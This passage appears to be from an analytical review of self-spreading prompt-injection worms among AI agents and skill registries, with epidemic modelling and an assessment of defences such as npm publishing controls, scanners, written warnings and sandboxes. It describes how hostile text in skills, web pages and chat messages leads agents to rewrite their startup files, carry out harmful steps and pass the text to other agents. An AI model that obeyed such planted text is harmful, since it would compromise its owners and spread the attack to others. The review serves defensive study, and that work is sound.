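Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put the text in its startup file, Sonnet removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its startup file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic makes Claude and has an interest in Sonnet's good result, but the study reports Haiku's poor result just as openly.

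Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect. A coding task reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the text on. The texts also spread less when the researchers presented the meetings as part of a social network, because the agents then trusted strangers less.

The most effective protection was one paragraph in the startup file that warned agents about self-spreading ideas and told them not to comply. With this warning, none of the four texts spread, and some of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete its copy.

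Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning by evolving more than 150 new variants over 15 generations, but none got further than one hop. The warning probably works so well because every successful text had to include an open request for agents to pass it on, which is exactly what agents are warned to look for. This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers don't rule out that a more sophisticated text could succeed. Written warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm.

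### Ideas that change as they spread

The researchers also sent the ideological texts through chains of up to ten hops, and many of them changed. One text that promoted rights for AI ended up describing a general practice of taking other minds seriously, and another about American dominance turned into a discussion of the computer systems the agents ran on. Most of the texts that kept their message were ones that agents copied at least partly word for word.

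*Thought Virus* tested a subtler influence and found that one biased agent passed its bias to a whole network of six, but the effect again weakened as it spread.

In the mind virus study, the altered texts went on spreading about as well as before. Restated text spread less well in AgentWorm, but the two studies counted infections differently. The mind virus study counted an agent in its ideological chains as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone, while AgentWorm required the text to keep its specific instructions. An attacker who wants agents to carry out a particular action would gain little from a text that spreads but no longer contains that instruction.

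### A social network for agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether their texts could spread through public posts. The method that had worked in the chain failed there. The agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts diluted the message so much that it never got beyond the first agent. The researchers had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash, but only with a hybrid method in which an ordinary script did the copying.

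They also searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts, from about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts at a mind virus. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. A few other agents reposted the messages, but there was no clear sign that anyone adopted the idea from them.

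Posts about an invented religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after the main account slowed down. But the idea was also popular with people, so some of the agents' owners may have been responsible for the continued posts.

The Moltbook search is some of the best evidence about self-copying text outside a laboratory, and it suggests that such text rarely spreads successfully. The search can't rule out successful spread, because the researchers started from a list of suspicious phrases and could have missed texts that didn't contain them.

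### From the laboratory to a registry

Neither study tested the newest models. AgentWorm tested five models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But when the researchers chose them, four were among the ten models most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The mind virus study covered models from more developers, but it evolved its texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so its rates for other models may be too low.

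Newer models may resist better, as Sonnet 4.6 did, but GPT-5.4's result is a reason not to assume so. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, note that planted instructions still succeed against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models. This doesn't show that a worm would spread among these models, because obeying a planted instruction once is easier than saving it and passing it on.

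The researchers also chose settings that favoured spread. AgentWorm's agents used OpenClaw's defaults in a quiet channel with no people watching. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are busier, that a person might notice a strange request to change an agent's instructions, and that some owners restrict what their agents can edit. They expect real spread to be slower and less successful at each hop. In the mind virus chains, agents usually had nothing to do when activated except talk to the one other agent they could reach.

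DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three attempts. An infected agent in a busy group chat might have many more than three chances with the same target, but each attempt also gives somebody another chance to notice, so the effect of repeated attempts is hard to judge.

The biggest gap is that neither study included a registry with moderators, scanners or takedowns. In AgentWorm's skill trials, the researchers installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% doesn't measure how often a hostile skill would get into a registry, stay there or attract users. The agents needed only permission to send messages, and none had to publish a new skill under its owner's account.

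One result from the mind virus study is relevant to whether a text could steal publishing credentials. The researchers tried to evolve a text that made agents give away secrets as it spread. Several attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely, but they had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

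## Epidemic models and what they assume

AgentWorm's success rates are for attacks by one infected agent on one target. Zhang and colleagues put those rates into a standard epidemic model to estimate what would happen among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. The model predicts that nearly all of them would end up infected. The arithmetic is right, but the prediction depends on assumptions about contact and cleanup that nobody has measured, and some of them fit a registry badly.

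### AgentWorm's projection

An outbreak grows if its reproduction number (new infections per infection) is above one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes the two basic models, which differ in whether recovery brings immunity. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model it does, so every outbreak eventually ends. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, those who recover can catch the infection again, and it may persist indefinitely at a level where new infections balance recoveries.

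Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model. In their tests the worm's text never disappeared by itself, but an owner might reset an agent, which could then catch the worm again. The formula for the steady level is:

infected share = 1 − (recovery rate ÷ infection rate)

If the recovery rate is at least as high as the infection rate, the worm dies out. Both are continuous rates, while the experiments and the cleanup assumption give figures per cycle of interaction. If each agent has k contacts per cycle, a share s of attempts succeed and owners clean a share c of infected agents, the conversion is:

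infection rate = ln(1 + k × s)

recovery rate = −ln(1 − c)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates, just as they can for yearly interest. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent five contacts. For Kimi-K2.5, with a success rate of 40%, the infection rate is ln 3, or 1.10. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the recovery rate is 0.051 and the infected share settles at about 95%, or 38,000 agents. If they clean 50%, the recovery rate is 0.69 and the infected share settles at about 37%, or 15,000 agents.

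| Success rate | Infected share at 5% cleanup | Infected share at 50% cleanup | Cleanup per cycle that would end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% | 37% | Over 67% |
| 63% (average of five models) | 96% | 51% | Over 76% |
| 84% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 97% | 58% | Over 81% |

For MiniMax-M2.5, the paper predicts that infections would approach the steady level in seven or eight cycles. Another passage gives about five, which is too fast for an outbreak that starts with one agent, because the number of infected agents can grow at most 5.2-fold per cycle and would still be below 4,000 after five cycles. The paper doesn't give the length of a cycle, so neither figure can be converted into hours or weeks.

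### How much cleanup would stop it

The last column of the table comes from looking at the same model from the defender's side. Early in an outbreak, nearly every contact is with an uninfected agent, so 100 infected agents infect another 100 × k × s in one cycle. Owners then clean a share c of the total. The outbreak shrinks if (1 + k × s) × (1 − c) is less than one, which is the same as:

k × s < c ÷ (1 − c)

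With 50% cleanup and five contacts per infected agent, the success rate must fall below 20% for the number of infected agents to shrink. At exactly 20%, 100 infected agents infect 100 more, and cleaning half of the 200 leaves 100. With only 5% cleanup, the success rate would have to fall to about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleanup alone can't prevent an ecosystem-wide outbreak, but they didn't test cleaning more than 50% of infected agents per cycle. By their formula, cleaning just over 81% per cycle would end the outbreak even on MiniMax-M2.5. That might be achievable if a cycle lasts a month, but probably not if it lasts an hour.

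The 20% threshold also assumes that owners can clean an agent in the same cycle in which it caught the worm. If they can clean only agents that were already infected when the cycle began, k × s must be below c itself, so the success rate has to fall below 10%.

The paper uses R0, the usual symbol for the reproduction number, to mean k × s. Its value is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. This counts new infections per cycle, not over the whole time an agent stays infected. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is closer to the usual meaning, and at 5% cleanup it is between 21 and 32. The difference matters for defenders because at 70% cleanup, the Kimi-K2.5 outbreak would die out even though its "R0" is 2.0.

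### Who meets whom

The model assumes equal mixing, meaning every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe this as the most basic approach when detailed contact data are missing. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of contacts between versions of the model, but within each version every agent had the same number.

With 5% cleanup, an agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average and makes 100 contacts in that time. The model treats these as 100 random draws from the whole population. An agent that talks to the same five others in every cycle can infect only those five, though it can reinfect any that are cleaned. An outbreak could still grow among such agents, but much more slowly than a ratio between 21 and 32 implies.

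Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per cycle, which they call conservative but don't support with a measurement. At the average success rate and 50% cleanup, their modeled outbreak dies out with one contact per cycle but persists in about 15% of agents with two.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured reproduction numbers in simulated groups of 30 people, each with a separate AI assistant. The people exchanged documents, and hostile text could pass from a document into an assistant's memory and from there into documents the assistant wrote. A server run by the attacker helped keep the copies intact. The study ran three groups with each of four models and began each run with three infected documents. Between 60% and 100% of the assistants became infected. Those infected in the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model.

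The number of infected assistants grew by about one every two steps instead of multiplying, because the assistants didn't come across infected documents often enough. In smaller groups, an uninfected assistant that read an infected document picked up the text 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of its reads were of infected documents. Spread was also uneven. In the groups of 30, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. Some were infected too late to spread anything, but 43% of those infected by step 30 infected nobody.

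These reproduction numbers aren't directly comparable with AgentWorm's. The attack was different, and a group of 30 is too small to show a reproduction number of 21 to 32. Each figure is based on only 19 to 30 early infections, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest figure. But the study is good evidence that an attack can have a high success rate per encounter and still spread fairly slowly.

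*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines the reproduction number as the number of times a compromised agent hands work or messages to others before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. The study measured something close to that chance. Agents that inherited another agent's half-finished harmful task carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases. The researchers didn't calculate a reproduction number, because the number of handoffs and the speed of recovery have to be measured in a running system.

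Assuming equal mixing can also hide an outbreak that spreads between two groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers. Each infected agent in the first group infects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. Each infected agent in the second group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the first. The infection would die out in either group alone, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.092, so the outbreak slowly grows. A defender who tested each group separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

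### Immunity and reinfection

If an owner who finds a worm resets the agent and also successfully restricts what it can edit, the agent becomes immune and the SIR model fits better. With Kimi-K2.5's success rate and 50% cleanup, the standard SIR equation implies that about 63% of agents would catch the worm at some point, but none would still have it at the end. In the SIS model, the infected share would stay at 37% indefinitely. Under equal mixing, immunity that comes only after infection doesn't change whether an outbreak starts.

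The assumption of no immunity is reasonable where owners only reset their agents. But the SIS formula covers only agents, so it understates the cleanup needed when files can also carry the worm. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected documents stayed in circulation. One kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and one line of infection stalled for 23 steps before it resumed. A reset assistant could therefore be reinfected by an old document, even if no other assistant was still infected.

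### What a registry changes

AgentWorm's model assumes that owners clean agents one by one while the rest keep spreading the worm's text, but a registry can act on all of them at once. Removing the shared skill would immediately stop new infections through AgentWorm's skill route, however many contacts each agent had.

At 5% cleanup per cycle, the number of infected agents would then halve about every 14 cycles. At Kimi-K2.5's success rate, early infections nearly triple each cycle, so removing the skill one cycle sooner would leave about a third as many infected agents.

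This advantage is smaller against a worm that publishes new copies from its victims' accounts, as ChainDrop did, because the registry then has to find many listings. It is also smaller where people keep their own copies of skills.

A registry also makes an infection harder to define, because one bad release can reach thousands of users without any of them passing it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats a shared release as an outside event that doesn't count toward the reproduction number. This makes sense for a release an attacker publishes by hand. For a registry worm, the useful reproduction number is the average number of new publishing accounts the worm takes over from each account it controls. By that count, ChainDrop's 444 packages may represent only a few dozen infections.

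### Hubs

Links between skills are highly concentrated, as they are in npm, and network theory suggests that this makes an infection harder to get rid of. In the SIS model, an infection persists if its spreading rate, the chance of infection divided by the chance of a cure, is above a threshold. Dezső and Barabási's *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* gives this threshold as the average number of contacts divided by the average of the squared number of contacts.

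If 100 agents have four contacts each, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If instead ten of them are hubs with 22 contacts each and the other 90 have two each, the average is still four, but the average of the squared contact counts rises from 16 to 52. The threshold falls to 4/52, or about 0.08. An infection can then persist at less than a third of the spreading rate it needed before, because hubs catch it easily and pass it to many others.

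Protecting the ten hubs, so that they can neither catch the infection nor pass it on, would leave every other agent with at most two contacts and raise the threshold to at least 0.5. Protecting ten of the other agents instead would barely change the threshold.

In the extreme case of an unlimited network with very large hubs, *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* finds no threshold, so even a barely contagious infection persists. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, found that protecting random members of such a network doesn't prevent major outbreaks even at unrealistically high coverage, while protecting the best-connected members sharply reduces the risk. Defenders don't need a perfect list of hubs, because in Dezső and Barabási's model any tendency to clean better-connected members faster produces a threshold above zero, even though cleaned members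 can catch the infection again.

Real networks are less extreme. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that a finite network always has a threshold, and *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* finds that tightly knit neighbourhoods give some protection. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that when hubs are less dominant, the threshold can still vanish in the SIS model but not in the SIR model, where recovered members become immune. A low threshold doesn't mean that many members are infected. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, an infection with a low spreading rate survives in only a tiny share of the network, which could explain why some computer viruses last for years without becoming common.

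Protecting a few hubs may not be enough against an infection that spreads at a rate far above the epidemic threshold. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (Wong and Tai, 2026) simulated a small network where infections leveled off at about 95% of machines. Isolating the five best-connected machines, 5% of the network, lowered this to between 60% and 70%. Isolating 1% or 2% had almost no effect.

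There is some evidence that hubs matter for AI assistants too. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run. Being well connected didn't make an assistant more susceptible. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others became infected.

The threshold formula doesn't apply directly to a registry, because it assumes infection travels both ways along a link. A popular skill can infect the skills that use it, but they can't infect it unless the worm steals its publisher's credential. The worst case would be a registry where the publishers of popular items also install many items from other people on machines that hold their own publishing credentials. The published concentration figures don't measure how common this is.

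### What a forecast would need

To forecast a worm in a skill registry, researchers would need to estimate how many further publishing accounts it would take over from each one. This is the product of four quantities, none of which anyone has measured for a skill registry:

- how many other publishers install the bad item before the registry removes it
- how often the item then runs, or an agent obeys it
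- how often the worm finds a way to publish there without a person's approval
- how often the new copy works

A forecast would also need data on who installs whose items, because averages don't show which accounts are highly connected. It would need the time between one infection and the next as well, which determines whether moderators can act before the worm spreads further.

Download counts are a poor substitute because they don't separate publishers from other users. *Pinning Is Futile* also warns that npm's counts can be noisy and inconsistent.

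npm could probably produce the first real figure by working out which stolen account led to which in a past outbreak such as ChainDrop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* built such family trees from its simulation logs. For npm, this would mean combining publication records with victims' own records of what they had installed. The result would apply to npm and not necessarily to a skill registry, where updates, permissions and moderation are different.

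Multiplying rough guesses wouldn't help much. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16. If the estimate were 1, the true value could be anywhere from 0.06, where the worm dies out almost immediately, to 16, where each generation is 16 times larger than the last.

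## Tests of the choke points

Defenders can lower a worm's reproduction number without knowing what the number is. Suppose each account a worm takes over would lead to three more being taken over. A control that fully protects the accounts that use it would then have to cover more than two thirds of all accounts to end the outbreak, assuming the protected accounts are typical. Several available controls work well where people use them, but that isn't enough if only a minority do.

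### Publishing credentials and second factors

A worm can't publish with a stolen login if the login has expired or if publishing also requires a person's approval. Expiry and approval both restrict the second of the four conditions, authority to publish.

Until October 2025, a developer could create an npm publishing token that never expired. New tokens last seven days by default and 90 at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). That December, GitHub revoked all of npm's older "classic" tokens and limited ordinary logins to two hours, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

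Token expiry dates do little against a fast worm. ChainDrop spread from the infected keyv to another owner's package in about three minutes, and a worm that fast can use a seven-day token as easily as a permanent one. The two-hour limit should help more. A maintainer who logs in once a week to publish is logged in for about 1% of the week, so a worm that arrived at a random moment would usually find no active login to use. Malware that stays on the machine could still wait for the next login.

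The evidence for a second login step is better, because ChainDrop's usual way of publishing depended on tokens that skip it. npm allows these tokens because nobody is present to complete the step during an automated release.

GitHub is gradually reducing what these tokens can do. Since the end of July, they haven't been able to create tokens, add maintainers or change publishing settings, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Before that, a thief with one leaked token could take over the account. But the tokens can still publish directly for now, and ChainDrop broke out four days after the change.

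Staged publishing is meant to replace them. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends that an automated workflow upload each release to a queue and that a maintainer approve it from a trusted device. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can't approve a release until npm has scanned it for malware. A worm with a stolen token could add releases to the queue but not publish them.

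A maintainer might still approve a bad release by mistake, especially if approving has become routine. GitHub's announcements don't give figures for how often maintainers catch bad releases or how many projects use the queue. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) counts staged publishing among the strongest new protections but says adoption is uneven because maintainers have to opt in.

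These measures take up maintainers' time. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends publishing by hand for security-critical libraries with a small, trusted group of maintainers, but warns that this can slow larger teams. Automated projects that still use tokens have to replace them at least every 90 days. GitHub also requires extra paperwork for legitimate security tools that resemble malware, and may block those their maintainers don't declare.

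Inconvenience can also weaken security. npm used to allow only one trusted workflow per package, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that the workflow couldn't handle. GitHub now allows several workflows per package. This removes a reason to keep the token, but any one of the workflows can publish the package, so maintainers have to protect each one they add. According to Socket, GitHub had earlier responded to complaints about its 2025 reforms by adding timelines and phased enforcement within days of asking maintainers for feedback.

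### Trusted publishing and provenance

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that, with trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from an automated workflow that the maintainer has named in advance. The workflow identifies itself with a short-lived credential instead of a stored token, so a worm on the maintainer's laptop finds no npm token for that package to steal.

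Trusted publishing moves the authority to publish to the project's repository and its workflow, which attackers have also abused. ChainDrop's attacker released the infected keyv through the project's own release process. Microsoft found that the worm itself could also publish through some trusted workflows, although it mostly used stolen tokens. Combining trusted and staged publishing should help, because an attacker who controlled the workflow would still need a maintainer's second factor.

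GitHub has also made workflows harder to hijack. Since June 2026, they no longer fetch outsiders' proposed code by default in the situations that attackers most often exploit. InfoQ notes that the change also applies to projects that were set to use an older version of the tool that fetches the code. The change probably closes the kind of route that started the May wave, but it wouldn't have stopped ChainDrop, which began with a maintainer's GitHub account.

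The security company Bloom Security found a flaw in trusted publishing that would have let an attacker release new versions of other people's packages without stealing a credential, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). More than 1,500 packages were exposed, not hijacked. Bloom Security reported the flaw on 6 June, and in early October GitHub began cancelling new trusted-publishing arrangements that don't produce a release within 48 hours.

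Packages released this way automatically get a provenance record. A valid record shows where a package was built, not that it is safe, and the infected keyv had one. A missing record can be more informative. Microsoft reports that many of ChainDrop's releases had no matching change in the project's public source code, because the worm had altered the finished packages directly. An installer could refuse a release without a record if earlier releases had one. This would protect only packages that normally have records. Santos-Grueiro found that these were about half of the popular packages that release regularly and a quarter of a random selection of packages.

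Some developers want authors to sign their packages personally, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the discussion that InfoQ summarises, one commenter replied that a compromised build system will sign a bad package too, and ChainDrop supports this point. The commenter thinks Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can release updates and because updates arrive after a delay. If authors kept their signing keys outside the build system, the keys would be harder to misuse, but authors would have to take part in every release, much as they do with staged publishing.

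Small projects may not be able to use trusted publishing. Robert, a technology blogger, points out that it works only with large build services. Maintainers who publish from anywhere else still need tokens, and everyone who switches depends on the security of a few companies.

### Scanning and review

A registry can target the third condition, that others fetch the bad item, by refusing or removing the item. Since late July 2026, npm has scanned releases before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that a release may go through, be held for manual review or be blocked, and that the publisher can appeal a block. The scan usually takes about five minutes.

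The scan's public record is poor so far. ChainDrop spread widely just a week after the announcement. The worm's first release of its own appeared three minutes after the infected keyv, which is less than the scan's usual delay, so npm may not yet have been holding every release. That doesn't explain why four packages with well-known malware passed the scan in September. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that GitHub's existing detection left hundreds of malicious packages online each day. Scanning earlier helps only with malware that the scanner can recognise. But the failures are more visible than the successes, because a release that npm blocks rarely makes the news.

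Skills are harder to scan than packages because a harmful instruction may be an ordinary sentence. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a scanner called SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. The scanner raised no false alarms, and its F1 score of 96.15% implies that it missed 20 of the malicious skills.

These results are probably too optimistic. Bhardwaj built both the scanner and the test collection, and took many of the malicious skills from published attacks, so a new kind of attack might be harder to catch. SkillFortify was also supposed to improve on ordinary pattern matching by analysing how information flows through a skill. According to the paper's introduction, this analysis found attacks that pattern matching misses, but according to the abstract, it found no additional malicious skills.

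SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4%. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. At its measured detection rate, SkillFortify would catch about 145 of the 157. If its false-alarm rate were 1.4%, it would also flag nearly 1,400 harmless skills, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. A registry would then have to block many honest publishers or hire people to check every flag.

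Kraishan measured how often such flags are correct for MCP servers, using a scanner that looks for security holes, not malware. Of 294 flags checked by hand, 56% were correct. The sample had equal numbers of flags for each kind of hole, and weighting each kind by how many servers it affected raises the figure to about two thirds. Flags for libraries without a properly fixed version were correct 93% of the time, compared with only 17% for flags for holes that let outsiders run commands. A registry could reasonably act on the first kind automatically, but not on the second.

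Scanners have let through harmful skills, including some used in real attacks and others that researchers built as tests. ClawHub scans every skill but doesn't require a person to review it, according to Zhang and colleagues. The official MCP registry leaves scanning to others, and Hugging Face's scans missed the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models.

### Takedown

Registries have usually removed malware quickly once somebody reported it. Detecting the Paperclip clones took three weeks and removing them took less than 12 hours, so faster removal would have made little difference.

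A self-copying worm can keep publishing while moderators work, as ChainDrop did for more than two hours. Cancelling the credentials a worm depends on would stop many copies at once. npm did this during the AntV wave in May 2026, but the cancellation also forced honest maintainers to repair their automated releases.

npm's 72-hour freeze after a change of email address gives the real owner of a hijacked account time to object, but a maintainer who is ill or travelling may not notice in time. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suggested extending the freeze to 30 days. Others replied that such a long freeze would need an exception for legitimate owners, which doesn't exist yet.

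### Blocked install scripts

Defenses at installation are meant to stop malware from running on arrival, which is the first condition. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, including those that compile code during installation. It also refuses dependencies from outside the registry unless a project allows them.

Blocking install scripts should work well against worms like ChainDrop, which started through one. According to Robert, pnpm, another program that installs npm packages, has blocked these scripts by default since January 2025, so users who kept that setting shouldn't have started ChainDrop just by installing an infected package. Nobody seems to have compared infection rates between pnpm and npm users, which would be a useful test.

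The control doesn't stop malware in a package's ordinary code, as in the MemTensor case, and it doesn't protect people who haven't updated. The Tensorlake variant used an install script three months after npm 12 came out, which suggests its author still expected to find many older installations.

Blocking scripts will also stop projects that rely on them from building until somebody approves the scripts they need. A developer in a hurry may approve everything, which would undo most of the benefit.

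### Waiting periods

A waiting period counters the third condition by delaying installation of a new release until scanners and researchers have had time to examine it. Since April 2026, pnpm has by default waited 24 hours before accepting a new release. npm has offered a similar setting since February but leaves it off by default. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* reports that two other installers, Yarn and Bun, also have such a setting. After ChainDrop, Microsoft advised developers to turn on npm's setting.

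There is a strong case for waiting before installing new releases from npm, where Santos-Grueiro found that malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A 24-hour wait would have kept out at least half of those releases, and probably nearly all of them. Waiting would also slow a worm that nobody had noticed. If it passed only between people who waited 24 hours, it could spread at most once a day, whereas ChainDrop needed three minutes.

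The same wait would achieve less on skill registries. Neither a one-day nor a three-day wait would have protected users from the Paperclip clones or from TrojanPony's four-month campaign. Waiting works only where somebody finds malware quickly, which so far has happened much more reliably on npm.

The main objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security fixes immediately, but an installer that applied the same wait to every release would hold them back for a day or more. Robinson and colleagues found that half of the vulnerabilities they studied took more than 59 months to get a fix, so the extra delay hardly matters for most vulnerabilities, but it matters a lot for one that attackers are already exploiting.

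Some developers dislike the delay for other reasons. One commenter in InfoQ's summary called it the "lowest tech solution" and an odd choice for a company with GitHub's ability to analyse code. Another replied that a delay keeps working even when attackers disguise their code in new ways, because it doesn't depend on up-to-date detection rules. npm's scan missed months-old malware in the September releases, which supports the second commenter's argument.

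### Pinned versions and inventories for skills

Pinning a version also helps block the third condition, if indirect dependencies are pinned too. It doesn't help anyone who starts with the bad version, and people who pin have to fetch security fixes themselves.

For MCP servers, Kraishan recommends that applications record a server's internet address and the fingerprint of its package at first use, then alert the user if either changes. Address alerts would be fairly rare because few servers had moved to a different host, but fingerprint alerts would be more common because every new version changes the fingerprint. A one-time review at installation gives much weaker protection. Among servers that changed their registry entry, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review of one of these servers would typically be out of date by the end of the day.

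Most skills have nothing like a lock file. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers record the exact version and source of every skill they reuse, and that skill installers warn about risky indirect dependencies. For each security-relevant pattern, between 60% and 78% of the links to skills with that pattern were indirect.

An inventory of dependencies shortens infections by helping people find out quickly that they have a bad item, although it doesn't remove any of the four conditions. It would be especially useful for copied skills, which a registry can't remove.

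Some tools make such records, including SkillFortify and, for MCP settings, MCPShield. Bhardwaj notes that MCPShield detects later changes but doesn't assess whether the original was safe. These tools are new, and inventories and lock files for skills are still mostly proposals.

### Rules, limits and sandboxes inside the agent

If hostile text reaches the agent, the remaining defences are the agent's judgement and the limits on what it can do. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of defence against AgentWorm with four of their five models. Without protection, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials.

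The researchers first added written rules to the agents' files, using three sets based on advice that OpenClaw users had published. The mildest set required agents to be careful with outside actions and untrusted content. The next added that web pages, messages and documents are data, not instructions. The strictest also barred agents from changing their own files because of instructions in a message, web page or skill. They tested each set against 180 attacks.

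| Written rules | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Don't change your own files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The strictest rules clearly helped, but they still failed more than a third of the time. The difference between the first two sets is too small to mean anything. The rise from 65% to 75% for skills could also be chance, since each figure comes from only 60 trials, although Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation.

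In the paper's epidemic model, the strictest rules wouldn't end an outbreak. With five contacts per cycle and 50% cleanup, a success rate of 37% still leaves about 34% of agents infected, compared with 52% without the rules. With 5% cleanup, about 95% of agents would be infected with or without the rules.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. Command limits let an agent run only a short list of harmless commands, or none. A sandbox runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment and discards any changes to files when the session ends.

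| Control | Saved the text | Carried out the harmful step | Passed the text on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Command limits | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command limits stopped the harmful step but barely affected the spread, because an agent can edit its own instruction file or send a message without running a command. The 0% in the last column means only that no trial completed all three steps. Infected agents with these limits might make an outbreak harder to end, because an owner who sees no harm has little reason to clean the agent. If the owner later relaxed the limits, the harmful step could run.

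The sandbox stopped everything because it prevents an agent from permanently changing its instruction file, so the text can't survive a restart, whichever model the agent uses. The trials therefore confirm that the sandbox works as intended. They don't show whether an agent might repeat the text to others during the session in which it first reads it. A sandboxed agent with access to a publishing credential might also be able to publish, but AgentWorm never attempted this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the sandbox itself could let a worm out.

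### Why one warning worked much better

AgentWorm's success against the strictest rules contrasts with the mind virus study, where one paragraph of warning stopped all four texts from spreading.

The wording of the rules probably explains part of the gap. The mind virus warning mentioned text that asks an agent to pass it on, but none of the rules in the AgentWorm trials did, so an agent had to work out that general advice about untrusted content applied. The success rate fell most when the rules mentioned a specific thing the worm did, changing the agent's files.

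Another difference is that the mind virus texts openly asked agents to spread them, while AgentWorm's text was worded neutrally, like routine set-up instructions, which an agent has more reason to follow. Skills were the most successful route under every set of rules, perhaps because agents normally follow instructions in something they have installed.

Zhang and colleagues give another explanation. In the failures they examined, the agent usually found the rule and the worm's text in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative and followed the more detailed one. This explains why an infected agent keeps obeying the text, but is less helpful in explaining why the agent saved the text there despite a rule against it.

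The models may also matter. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to defeat their warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the AgentWorm trials used MiniMax, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models. The number of attempts seems a less likely explanation, because AgentWorm could try up to three times in each trial, while Papadopoulos and colleagues tried many more variants and still failed.

Testing the mind virus warning against AgentWorm on the same four models would show how much the wording matters. Until someone does, the near-zero result is a good reason to add such a warning, which takes almost no effort, but not to rely on it.

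### How people set up their agents

The most effective of these controls also seems to be the least used. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw settings file they could find on GitHub. Of the 104 files they found, 82 remained after they removed duplicates and unreadable files. None of the 82 turned on the sandbox and three limited commands, while 51 (62%) required a login from anyone connecting to the agent. A login keeps strangers out, but AgentWorm arrives through channels and skills that the agent already uses.

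Many of these files were templates that may not be in use. Only 36 were backups of settings that people had used, and 14 belonged to active agents, while OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations. None of these 50 files had a sandbox, but the true rate of sandboxing could still be as high as about 7%. People who post their settings publicly may also be less careful than others. The survey is good evidence that sandboxing was uncommon, but not that nobody used it.

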